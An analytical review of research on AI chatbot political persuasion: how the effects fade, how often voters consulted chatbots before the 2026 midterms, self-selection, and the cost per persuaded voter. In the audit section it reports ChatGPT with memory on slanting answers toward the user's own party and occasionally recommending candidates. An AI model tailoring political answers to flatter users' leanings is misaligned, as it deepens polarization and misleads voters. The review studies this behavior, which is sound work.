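In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues sent a new survey to everyone who had taken part in their contest between chatbots and human persuaders. Of the 4,055 people in the experiments on policy attitudes, 2,782 rated the policies again, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among these respondents, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

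The AI was still 1.5 points ahead of the humans, but that doesn't mean its effect was more durable. Its effect was larger to begin with, so more of it could fade before it became undetectable. The AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%, but given the margins of error, either figure could be as high as 26%. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the AI's effect faded faster, though they had some reason to expect it to. The AI's long, rapid replies may give people less chance to think of objections, and attitudes that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner.

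These figures don't fit the common assumption that persuasion wears off at a constant rate. If people kept 40% of the effect every month, they would have 16% after two months and about 0.01% after ten. An effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point, but the researchers measured 1.9 points. Some participants answered after only five months, but even they would have kept just 1% at that rate, which is still below the plausible range for the measured result. To have 14% left after ten months at a constant rate, people would need to keep 82% each month, about twice what researchers found after the first month.

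A better description is that people lose most of the effect quickly and keep a small part of it for a long time. For example, suppose 14% of the effect is permanent and the other 86% shrinks to 30% of its size each month:

share left after t months = 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.30ᵗ

This formula leaves 40% of the change after one month, 22% after two, 16% after three and 14% after ten. Its match with the two measurements isn't evidence for it, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can always fit two measurements. A loss that keeps slowing but never stops would fit just as well, and would leave about 9% after two years instead of 14%. The averages also don't show whether everyone keeps a seventh of the change or one person in seven keeps all of it.

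The two measurements also come from different experiments. The one-month figure comes from conversations with GPT-4o on a wide range of issues, while the later one comes from conversations with newer models on ten policies that elite debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well. If the conversations with newer models made a more lasting impression from the start, their effect may have faded more slowly at first than the formula suggests. To settle this, researchers would have to question the same participants several times, beginning within days of the conversation.

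### What can distort a follow-up?

Some participants don't answer the follow-up survey, and those who do may differ from the rest. If people who found the chatbot convincing are more willing to answer, the researchers will overestimate how much of the effect lasts. A cautious estimate assumes that everyone who dropped out returned to their original opinion. When Lin and colleagues made this assumption, their estimate fell from 34% to 25%.

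Another remedy is to give extra weight to returning participants who resemble the ones who left. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) used this method in an experiment where a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories about the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. About a month later, participants who had talked with the chatbot scored 3.3 points lower than the control group on belief in other popular conspiracy theories. After weighting, the difference was 2.3 points and no longer statistically significant. Weighting can only correct for characteristics the researchers recorded, so it can't rule out that people left for some other reason connected to their opinions.

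Memory can also distort the results, because people who remember the answer they gave after the conversation may repeat it to seem consistent, even if they have drifted back to their old view. Lyu and colleagues waited two weeks partly to reduce this risk. The risk is much smaller after ten months, when few people will remember where they placed a slider.

Participants may also have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain an effect that is still there months later. That argument is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't apply to the 11 points that disappeared, some of which may never have been a change of opinion. If so, people's real opinions changed less on the day than the surveys showed, and a larger share of that change lasted.

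Between the conversation and the follow-up, people also hear from the other side. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the effect of a chatbot that had argued for conspiracy theories. So the measured effect can fall because people forgot the chatbot's arguments or because they remembered them but heard better ones. It can also disappear without any change in the persuaded group, if a public debate later gives the control group the same information. An estimate meant to predict opinion in a real campaign should include this contact with other views, because voters will have it too. But the size of the drop will then depend on how much people hear about the issue, so a result for a policy question that gets little attention may not hold for one that is in the news every day.

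### Do conspiracy beliefs last better?

Costello and colleagues wrote in their 2024 paper, as quoted by Nieman Lab, that the fall in conspiracy beliefs "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months". If so, it lasted far better than the change in political opinions, which had shrunk by more than half after one month.

In 2026, the journal *Science* warned readers about errors in the paper's public data and in how the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers told the journal a corrected analysis gave results of the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two experiments of their own. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand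 published corrected data, with a summary stating that the effect "remained 2 months later". The main finding looks secure, but the evidence that the effect lasts is narrower, because only the first of the paper's two experiments, with 748 people in the corrected sample, included the follow-ups at ten days and two months.

The difference could be real. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, and believers often base it on particular pieces of evidence. If they learn that a supposedly impossible detail has an ordinary explanation, they lose a reason for the belief, and forgetting the conversation will not by itself restore it. A view on taxes or immigration also depends on values and party loyalty, which a few new facts do not change. After the conversation, those loyalties can lead the person back to their original view.

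People may also encounter different information afterwards. Parties and news organizations keep arguing about policy, so a persuaded person soon hears the case for their old opinion again. Many conspiracy theories, by contrast, are decades old and rarely in the news. If this is right, a change would fade faster in people whose friends or favourite websites keep repeating the theory.

Political content alone does not seem to make a change short-lived. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that a large amount of accurate, balanced information lastingly increased Republicans' belief that the 2020 and 2024 elections were free from widespread fraud. This belief is highly partisan but concerns a matter of fact, which suggests that how long a change lasts depends more on whether it involves a fact or a preference than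 on whether the subject is political.

Part of the difference might come from how researchers measure the beliefs. Participants in the conspiracy studies rate a statement that often includes the evidence they mentioned. Costello and colleagues point out that someone could lower that rating because one piece of evidence was wrong while still believing in the conspiracy. That smaller change might be easy to maintain. When the researchers left the participants' evidence out of the statement, the immediate effect was about as large as before, but they did not repeat this check after two months.

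If people had become more sceptical in general, they should also be more sceptical about a new event. The evidence is mixed. In July 2024, Costello and colleagues tested a chatbot on people with conspiracy beliefs about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Two months later, after a gunman had hidden on Trump's property in an apparent second attempt, they surveyed 270 of these people again. Those who had talked with the chatbot about the first attempt had about half the control group's odds of thinking that the truth about the second would be hidden from most people. If half the control group thought so, about a third of the chatbot group did. This result held after weighting for dropout.

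The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was larger, with 872 people, and the researchers had registered their analysis in advance. They asked about a deadly attack on a Michigan church that had happened since the experiment. People who had talked with the chatbot were just as likely as the control group to hold conspiracy beliefs about the attack. Using the more sensitive method described above, the researchers estimated that 12% of the change in beliefs about Kirk's death carried over to the church attack. That estimate has the same weakness as the one for candidates. Participants in neither experiment were asked again about the original event, so the results don't show whether they kept their new view of it.

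### Advertising and the date of the vote

Researchers saw political persuasion fade quickly before they studied chatbots. In a field experiment published in 2011, Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw randomly assigned when and how heavily the incumbent's television advertisements ran in different parts of Texas during the early months of the 2006 campaign for governor. Pollsters interviewed about 1,000 voters a day during the experiment. The advertisements strongly affected voting preferences in the week they aired, but the effect faded rapidly afterwards.

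Seth Hill, James Lo, Lynn Vavreck and John Zaller found a similar pattern in 2013, using surveys and election results instead of a randomized experiment. Most of the effect of advertising disappeared quickly in both the 2000 presidential election and the 2006 state and congressional elections, but in the presidential race a small part lasted for at least six weeks. This resembles the pattern for chatbots, though the two kinds of evidence are not directly comparable. The advertising studies measured the effect on whole populations, in which many people never saw the advertisements and most who did also saw the opponent's. The chatbot studies followed people who had all had the conversation.

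If chatbot persuasion fades in a similar way, its effect on an election depends heavily on when the conversations happen. Applying the formula above to the 12.9-point effect, a conversation the day before the vote would leave attitudes shifted by nearly 13 points at the vote, one a month earlier by about 5, and one ten months earlier by just under 2. A campaign that can pay for a fixed number of conversations would then do best to hold them as late as possible, although many people vote early or by post.

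It is still unclear how close to the election a conversation must happen to keep much of its effect, because the political studies measured opinions within minutes of the conversation and then not again for a month. If most of the effect fades gradually over that month, a conversation in the last week keeps much of it. If most of it fades within a day or two, as the quick fading of advertisements' effects might suggest, even that conversation has an effect of only about 5 points by election day.

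Persuasion late in a campaign may also have less effect to begin with. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, mail and other campaign contact in American general elections, and estimated that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Contact long before the election sometimes changed preferences measured right away, but this effect had faded by election day. Close to the vote, most people have already chosen a side and heard the main arguments. The small effects that Lin and colleagues found for Harris and Trump, whom voters knew well, fit this pattern. A campaign may therefore have to choose between an early conversation that voters will mostly forget and a late one that moves them less. Ballot questions that few people have thought about could be an exception, because opinions on them may still be easy to change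 in the final days.

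## How often do people discuss politics with chatbots?

Before the 2026 American midterm elections, between 8% and 40% of adults said they used AI for election information, depending on the question. Anthropic's records show that about 0.5% of conversations with Claude were about elections in late September, rising to more than 5% on Election Day. Most people wanted information, and very few asked whom to vote for.

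### Why do the surveys disagree?

The lowest estimate comes from the Pew Research Center. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that 8% of American adults were using chatbots to get information about the election in mid-October, mainly to learn about candidates and check facts. About half of American adults use chatbots, so this is roughly one chatbot user in six.

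*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a higher figure from AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. In late September, 21% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Fewer said the same about finding out how to vote (12%) or register (10%), or deciding whom to vote for (10%).

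The highest figure, 40%, comes from two American non-profits, the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, and appears in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a report by Princeton University researchers for the Algorithms+Elections Project. In May, a fourth survey, by the polling firm Change Research, asked registered voters which sources they were likely to use to learn about candidates, and 15% were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot (*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026).

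| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Adults | Using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Change Research | Registered voters | Being likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
| AP-NORC | Adults | Having used AI, or planning to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% |
| National Conference on Citizenship and Carter Center | Adults | Having used AI for election-related information | 40% |

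Differences in wording explain the gap between Pew's 8% and AP-NORC's 21% better than chance or timing does. Pew counted what people were already doing, while AP-NORC also counted plans, which people don't always carry out. Pew also asked about chatbots, while AP-NORC asked about AI, which some people may take to include the AI summaries above search results. The gap is much larger than AP-NORC's 2.9-point margin of error, and Pew asked closer to the election, when use should have been higher.

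The Algorithms+Elections Project describes the 40% figure as covering any election-related use of AI. Someone who had asked ChatGPT about the 2024 election might therefore count toward it, although Pew's question would exclude them. This explanation is tentative because the project doesn't quote the original question.

Pew's figure is the best guide to how many people had conversations like those in the persuasion experiments, because it measures actual use of chatbots. But it leaves out everyone who first asked a chatbot about the election in the last two weeks of the campaign, and the records from Claude suggest that many people did.

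Many more people read AI-written political text without opening a chatbot. In the Change Research poll, 62% of voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, and the Algorithms+Elections Project cites a survey in which 65% of Americans said they saw AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. A summary is a weaker treatment than a conversation, though, because it is short and doesn't respond to the reader's reasons.

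In the Change Research poll, 21% of voters under 35 expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 8% of those over 65. Voters who hadn't decided which party to support for Congress were less likely to expect this (9%) than Democratic voters (15%) or Republican voters (17%), and they also expected to use every other source less. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* argues that even 15% of voters could decide a close race. However, 15% is the share who might consult a chatbot, and only some of them would change their vote as a result.

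### What do company records show?

A company can count conversations directly, whereas surveys rely on people to remember and report what they did. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives results from 250,000 conversations from one week, and Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives figures for Election Day, 3 November. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), an article in the newsletter Free Systems, analyses data that Anthropic released for April and May.

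| Period in 2026 | What the figure counts | Share of American conversations with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Conversations mainly about politics and public records | About 0.5% |
| 21 to 27 September | Conversations that touch on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| 21 to 27 September | Conversations about elections or voting | 0.51% |
| 21 to 27 September | Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for | About 0.01% |
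| 3 November | Conversations that touch on politics | About 10% |
| 3 November | Conversations about elections or voting | More than 5% |

The spring and September figures for elections are almost the same but measure different things. In the spring data, each conversation has one main subject, and "politics and public record" ranked 66th of 189, level with home furnishing. The 5.75% includes any conversation that touches on a political or social issue, such as a student's research on public policy or a question about government services.

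Requests for voting advice were so rare that the estimate is based on very few cases. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, 0.51% is about 1,275 and 0.01% is 25. The true share may be even lower, since 0.01% is the upper end of Anthropic's range of uncertainty, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026).

Between late September and Election Day, the share of conversations about elections rose about tenfold. Other political conversations didn't become more common, making up a little over 5% of the total in September and no more than about 5% on Election Day. People who used Claude for political subjects all year seem to have continued as before, while the election brought a short burst of questions about voting.

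The primaries, in which parties choose their candidates, had a similar but much smaller effect. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later. Politics rose from about 0.4% of conversations in April to 0.5% in May in the eight states, while its share barely changed in the others. The primaries raised the share by an estimated 0.1 percentage points, or about 20%. Eight states are a small group, but the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, because only two of 210 subjects rose more in those states than politics did.

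This timing matters because people who ask a chatbot about a ballot on the day they vote have no time to forget the answer before voting. But some of the Election Day conversations could not have affected a vote. People who had already voted by post may have asked about the results, and others may only have wanted to know where to vote. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had prepared Claude to give official counts on election night and answer questions about polling places.

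### Conversations are not people

The September figures count conversations, and one person can have hundreds of them. The figures therefore don't show that only one Claude user in 200 asked about the election.

Suppose 1,000 people each have 100 conversations with a chatbot in a month. If 160 of them, close to the one in six that Pew's survey implies, each ask about the election in three conversations, that makes 480 of the 100,000 conversations, or 0.48%. This is almost exactly Anthropic's figure, so the survey and the records could both be right. But 16 people who each ask in 30 conversations would also produce 480, so the share of conversations alone doesn't show how many people raise the subject.

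The same arithmetic doesn't fully explain the figures on voting advice. In this example, 0.01% is 10 conversations, so at most 10 of the 1,000 people, or 1%, asked for a recommendation that month. AP-NORC found that 10% of all adults had used AI to decide whom to vote for or planned to do so. Part of the difference must come from people who only planned to, since late September was early for many voters to choose. The two figures also measure different behaviour. A voter who asks where two candidates stand on health care and then picks one has used AI to decide, but hasn't asked the chatbot for a recommendation.

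Counting conversations also gives long and short ones equal weight. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. If he used a single chat, it would count as one conversation, the same as a one-line question about when the polls close. Johnson's exchange is much closer to the conversations in persuasion experiments, which last several turns and contain dozens of factual claims.

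All these records come from Claude, whose users are not representative of the public. In the United States, their most common subjects are business operations, homework, promotional writing and starting a business. Someone who uses a chatbot mostly for work may have many conversations that aren't about politics. Those conversations lower the share that are political, but they don't make that person any less likely to ask about an election.

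Even a small share of chatbot conversations can involve a lot of people. According to *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, Facebook executives used to point out that politics made up only about 6% of what users saw in their feeds. This did not settle the argument about Facebook's influence, because 6% of a very large total is still a lot of political content.

### What did voters ask for?

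Most people who asked Claude about the midterms wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. The same pattern appears in the spring data, where nearly half of the political conversations ended with an explanation, more than a fifth with an analysis or summary, and only 3% with advice or a recommendation. Voters who spoke to NPR had used chatbots to make tables comparing candidates for governor, check viral claims and research minor races with little news coverage.

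Anthropic found an exception in judicial races and ballot measures, where people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or choose, probably because voters have less information about them. In a Senate race, most people can tell from the party label which candidate they will probably prefer, and they learn more from months of news and advertising. Many states leave party labels off the ballot in judicial elections, and ballot measures never have them. Candidates for judge often avoid saying how they would rule, and a measure may be a long paragraph of legal language. A list of positions is of little use to someone who has never heard of either candidate unless they have help deciding which positions matter.

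The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Rand, an expert on AI persuasion and one of the researchers behind the conspiracy experiments, used a chatbot to choose candidates in a local school board election. He uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asked which candidates best matched his values. Friends who knew more about local politics agreed with his reasoning.

These are also the contests in which a chatbot could most easily change a vote. If people ask for help mainly when they have no firm opinion, those conversations could have a larger average effect than the small effects found for Harris and Trump suggest. That effect would appear in local results and referendums, which national polls on parties and candidates don't cover.

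### Does ChatGPT take the user's side?

The replies people get matter as much as how often they ask. Researchers usually test chatbots by sending questions through a developer interface, which leaves out much of what ordinary users get, including the company's instructions to the chatbot and its memory of their earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project instead tested ChatGPT through people's own accounts. In the last four days before the polls closed, it recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races.

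Each participant installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT a set of political questions, each twice with memory on and twice with it off. Some questions were about candidates' positions, the Trump administration or local election news. Others asked for voting advice, such as which Senate candidate in Texas to choose if the cost of living mattered most. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Neither model was told whether ChatGPT had used its memory.

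ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice, so some answers with and without memory would differ by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted the usual difference between two answers to the same question with memory off:

effect of memory = average gap between an answer with memory and one without − average gap between two answers without memory

If the first gap were 0.6 points and the second 0.5, memory would account for 0.1 points. The project found an effect of roughly that size on its seven-point scale, or 0.12 SD. When it took the direction of the change into account, it found that memory made answers slightly more favourable (by 0.10 SD) to the user's own party, whether Democratic or Republican.

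The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasized, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or in the sources ChatGPT used. Some answers changed far more than the average. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, asked whom to vote for in the Senate race. ChatGPT gave a neutral answer with memory off but recommended the Democratic candidate with memory on, and the judges gave that recommendation the most pro-Democratic rating possible.

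The judges found such recommendations in only two of 576 answers to the voting-advice questions, both with memory on. However, McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on the day before the election that chatbots were recommending candidates. Both findings can be true. The audit covered only ChatGPT, and other chatbots may behave differently. Even at the rate in the audit, a million requests for voting advice would produce about 3,500 recommendations.

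The researchers call their results preliminary, and the slant in everyday use could be larger. Even with memory off, chatbots can often see a user's name and approximate location, so the comparison may miss some personalization. The researchers also wrote the questions, in wording that revealed little about the user's politics. Johnson, however, told ChatGPT that he usually voted Republican but not for candidates from Trump's movement, and a chatbot can adapt to views stated in the conversation even without memory.

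### A different direction from the experiments

In persuasion experiments, the chatbot either argues against the participant's view or takes a side the researchers have assigned. The audit suggests that an ordinary chatbot leans slightly towards the user's side instead.

This difference changes how the conversations could affect public opinion. Suppose a country has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and chatbots move each of them one point further towards their own side. Average opinion stays the same, but the parties are now two points further apart. If the chatbots instead argued against each person's views and were equally persuasive, the parties would be two points closer together. An experiment that only tests opposing arguments can therefore give the wrong direction for the effect on polarization, even if it correctly measures how persuasive those arguments are.

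It is unclear whether a slight lean towards the user's side changes opinions at all. Answers that agree with the user probably have less effect than opposing ones, because people who already hold a view can't move much further towards it. The audit's 0.10 SD measures how slanted the answers were, so it doesn't show how much they changed anyone's attitude.

A chatbot that agrees with its users might affect how sure they are rather than which side they take. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select points that support the way a voter already leans, so that the voter becomes more confident without learning much. Rand gave The Philadelphia Inquirer a similar warning about chatbots reflecting their users' biases. If they are right, researchers who ask only which candidate people prefer, and not how certain they are, would miss much of the effect.

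### Who can study these conversations?

Outside researchers have few ways to learn what people discuss with chatbots. They can use companies' published analyses, but companies often design these to answer their own questions. They can also use public collections of chats, which contain too much casual use to be representative. The Princeton researchers recruited users instead, but they only saw answers to questions they had written themselves.

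In February 2026, Anthropic began a pilot that gave outsiders more access by letting three research groups design their own studies of how people use Claude (Anthropic, 2026). A group at Stanford University studied how people work with AI, one at the University of Oxford how people feel while using it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, how much time it saves programmers. None of the studies was about politics, but a study of political conversations would face the same rules.

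Each group used a sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers never read the conversations. Instead, they wrote questions, such as what kind of advice the user wanted, and Claude answered them for every conversation. Software then grouped similar answers into categories, and the researchers received descriptions of the categories and the share of conversations in each. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, accuracy, confidential business information and details that might help people misuse Claude. Otherwise it had no say over the findings, and the groups could publish results that made the company look bad. Anthropic also released the category data publicly.

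According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company left out conversations from business customers on its Team and Enterprise plans and from developers who build Claude into their own products. The software dropped categories that contained too few users or conversations. Staff also edited or removed categories that described how people had got around Claude's safeguards. These made up between 1.8% and 3.3% of the categories in each study. A privacy team at Imperial College London tried to identify users from the remaining data and could not.

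The biggest limitation for research on politics is that nobody could check Claude's judgments against the conversations. Anthropic warns that if a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will give one even when there is almost no evidence for it. If researchers asked which party each user supports, Claude might assign a party to someone who only wanted help with a tax form. Including "unclear" as a possible answer would reduce this problem. The three groups tested their questions on a public collection of chats that they could read, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's data.

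Researchers in the pilot also couldn't follow people over time, because each study drew its own random sample of conversations. They could see how many people asked about a tax proposal in May, but not whether the same people described it differently in June. The company's control over the data is a familiar problem in social media research, where academics long depended on Facebook and other companies for access.

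Even access to every conversation would not show whether chatbots change people's minds. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about a ballot measure, and 60 end the conversation by writing that they will vote for it. Some of them already supported it, others would have decided the same way after reading a newspaper, and a few will change their minds before they vote. The records would not show what these people thought beforehand or what they would have done without the chatbot.

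Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve this, because people who ask about a measure may already differ from those who don't. The comparison between states with early and late primaries avoids that problem, but it only shows that elections lead people to ask chatbots about politics. To find out whether the chatbots' answers change opinions, researchers need an experiment with a control group, like the eight-week one by Velez and colleagues.

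## Does persuasion work on people who choose the conversation?

Persuasion can work on people who choose a political conversation, but a standard survey experiment doesn't show how well. In studies of partisan news, people who sought it out were usually somewhat harder to persuade than people who avoided it. Voters who want advice on a contest they know little about may instead be easier to persuade than those who don't want it, but an experiment on California ballot measures was too small to settle that.

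### What the average hides

The result of a survey experiment is an average over people who would have chosen the conversation and people who would not:

average effect = share of choosers × effect on choosers + share of others × effect on others

Suppose the average effect is 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 10% of participants would have chosen the conversation. If choosers move 4 points, the others must move about 10.7 to produce that average (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10.7 ≈ 10). If choosers move 16 points, the others must move about 9.3. The experiment can therefore produce the same average whether choosers are harder or easier to persuade than the others, because nine in ten participants would not have chosen the conversation.

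Outside the survey, only the 10% of people who choose the conversation have it. If they move 4 points, average opinion in the population moves 0.4 points, and if they move 16, it moves 1.6. A forecaster who multiplied the survey's average effect of 10 points by 10% would predict a shift of 1 point in both cases. Recruiting more participants wouldn't correct the forecast, since it would only make the estimate of that average more precise.

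### Viewers with a remote control

Political scientists faced this problem when they studied the American cable channels Fox News, which leans right, and MSNBC, which leans left. Fox viewers are more conservative than other people, but many were conservative before they started watching. In *Partisan Media Are Not Destroying America*, Arceneaux describes how he and Martin Johnson adapted the standard experiment to deal with this.

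In one experiment on the 2010 health care debate, some participants had to watch a partisan programme that shared their politics, some had to watch one from the other side, and some watched entertainment. A final group got a remote control and could switch between the programmes. Having to watch either partisan programme pushed liberals and conservatives further apart. The group with the remote control ended up much less polarized.

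That difference could arise only because fewer people watched the partisan programmes, or also because those who did were harder to influence. To find out, Arceneaux and Johnson ran experiments in which they asked people what they liked to watch before assigning them a programme. In one experiment, about taxes on high earners, partisan news polarized people who preferred entertainment more than people who preferred news. A programme that shared the news-seekers' politics had almost no effect on them, but one from the other side did affect them. Arceneaux and Johnson concluded that the people most likely to be swayed by partisan news are also the most likely to avoid it.

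However, people who chose what to watch could still be affected. Good Authority's *the importance of selective exposure* describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers with *Hannity and Colmes*, a political debate show. The show did not reduce trust in government among participants who could choose what to watch, because the people whose trust it might have lowered mostly avoided it. But it made both those who chose it and those who had to watch it less confident that they could affect politics.

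### Asking for preferences, then randomizing

Brian Gaines and James Kuklinski showed in 2011 that when there are only two options, researchers can work out the effect on choosers without asking anyone's preferences. The researchers compare a group that is free to choose the treatment with a group that cannot have it, then divide the difference by the share of the free group who chose it. If 10% of the free group choose a political chat and the whole group averages 0.4 points higher than the other group, the effect on choosers is 4 points. Velez and colleagues did the same division for the people their hidden arguments reached.

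The division also multiplies the margin of error by ten, so the study needs about 100 times as many participants as a standard experiment to be equally precise. Researchers who ask for preferences first, and then randomize among the 10% who want the conversation, need only about ten times as many. But they have to assume that people would do what they say.

In *Persuading the Enemy* (2019), De Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues combined the two approaches and checked that assumption. They asked 7,298 Americans whether they would rather read an article from Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network, a cooking channel. After some unrelated questions and tasks, half the participants chose an article and the other half received one at random. The Fox article opposed legalizing marijuana, and the MSNBC article supported it. The researchers then combined the answers to ten questions about drugs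 into a scale, shown here as 0 to 100.

Among people who preferred the cooking channel, those who had to read Fox gave answers 4 points more conservative than those who had to read MSNBC. The difference was 3.5 points among people who preferred Fox. Among people who preferred MSNBC, it was 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. The ordering resembles Arceneaux and Johnson's, but the gap between 4 and 3.5 points is far too small to show that people who prefer Fox are harder to persuade.

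Arceneaux and Johnson found that opposing arguments hardened people's views, but de Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues estimated that the gap between Fox and MSNBC readers would shrink from 16 points to 10 if each side read the other's article. Marijuana divided the parties less than health care did, which may have made it easier to accept an argument from the other side. The chatbot experiments, in which people move towards opposing arguments, fit the second result better.

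Between 16% and 19% of the participants who were free to choose picked a different article from the one they had said they preferred. This makes the estimates fragile. If people who say they prefer a source respond even 1 or 2 points differently on the scale from people who actually choose it, the true effect on choosers could be zero. Stated preferences would probably be even less accurate at predicting who will discuss politics with a chatbot next month.

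The three-way choice also made political news look more popular than it is. When de Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues offered several kinds of entertainment in a pretest, so many people chose entertainment that the full study would have needed a much larger sample, which they could not afford. Chatbot users have even more options, since they can ask about anything.

### The cost of getting voters to talk

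Chen and colleagues measured how persuasive a chatbot was and, separately, how hard it was to get people to talk to it. Their immigration experiment also had a group that watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supported lower college fees for undocumented students. On a five-point scale that averaged three questions, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points immediately and 0.21 points five weeks later, compared with 0.35 and 0.20 for the video. The share of people who supported the lower fees rose by about 13 percentage points in both groups, and about 5 points of that remained after five weeks.

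People kept 57% of the chatbot's effect by the first measure and less than 40% by the second. The second measure uses one question instead of three and counts only whether a person supports the policy, not how strongly. Chen and colleagues based their cost estimates on the second measure, treating each additional supporter after five weeks as a vote gained. With an effect of 5 percentage points, a campaign needs 20 conversations for each additional supporter.

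To learn what a conversation costs, they advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms, first offering users no payment and then offering $1. They compared these trials with recruitment through Prolific and with YouTube ads that viewers cannot skip.

| Way of reaching people | Cost per conversation or view | Estimated cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, unpaid chat | $3.68 | $74 |
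| Meta advertisement, $1 for the chat | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the range in the published version as $48 to $75. The chatbot's advantage depends on Chen and colleagues' assumption that a chatbot keeps its full survey effect in real life, while a video advertisement keeps only 1%. They had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect would survive on YouTube, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. They used the lowest answer because field experiments often find almost no effect of campaigning and experts tend to overestimate persuasion.

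With the median answer instead, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues used an advertising price of $50 per thousand views, an estimate from people who had worked on the 2024 campaign, but Google's figures were between $2.70 and $8.10. At those prices, a persuaded voter would cost $5 to $16 even if only 1% of the video's effect survived.

If the $100 figure is right, chatbots are cheaper only if their effect in a real campaign is at least half to three-quarters of their effect in the survey, depending on how the campaign finds people. Nobody measured whether it is, and the calculation assumes that people who click on an advertisement are persuaded as much as paid participants. Chen and colleagues had some reason to doubt this, because when they compared transcripts, Prolific participants were more willing to engage with the chatbot than people who came from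 Meta.

The trials also show how few people choose to talk to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73, or about nine in a thousand, wrote at least two messages. The cost per persuaded voter is $53 when counting all 102 conversations with at least one message from the person, and about $73 when counting only those with at least two.

Even if support rose by the full 5 points among those 73 people, average support among everyone who saw the advertisement would rise by only about 0.04 points. That is slightly less than the 0.05 points Chen and colleagues assumed for a video after cutting its effect by 99%. At the same response rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes. Prolific is cheaper per vote, but it has only about 110,000 American users, so it could supply only 5,500 votes.

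The same group's later comparison with campaign videos showed that newer chatbots persuade more than the ones in these experiments. Greater persuasiveness reduces the number of conversations a campaign needs per vote, but it doesn't make people more likely to start one.

### Could people who want advice be easier to move?

Viewers of partisan news watch in large part because they have strong opinions. The Claude users who wanted help with judicial races and ballot measures may not have had strong opinions about them, which could make them easier to persuade. Zaller's account of persuasion also allows that some people who choose a political conversation are easy to persuade. He argued that moderately informed people are the most persuadable, because they follow politics enough to encounter a message but not enough to argue against it.

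There is little direct evidence that advice-seekers are undecided. The Change Research poll suggested the opposite for candidates, but a person can firmly support a party and still have no view on ballot measures.

The best available test is *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, which recruited 1,463 California voters about four weeks before the November 2024 election. It assigned each voter one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties. Half could consult a chatbot that took its answers from the state's official voter guide, and the other half had the guide itself. The chatbot was not instructed to favour either side.

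It helped people find information. They correctly answered 89% of the harder questions about their measure, compared with 76% for those using the guide, and were about half as likely to be very sure of a wrong answer. A week later, when neither group could look anything up, the two groups scored the same. After the election, the researchers asked participants how they had voted. The effects below are in percentage points, and the last column gives the smallest true effect that a study of this size would detect four times out of five.

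| Ballot measure | Effect of the chatbot on voting yes | Plausible range | Smallest reliably detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher minimum wage | +1 | −10 to +12 | 16 |
| Local rent control | +9 | −5 to +22 | 19 |
| Tougher criminal penalties | +9 | −3 to +21 | 18 |

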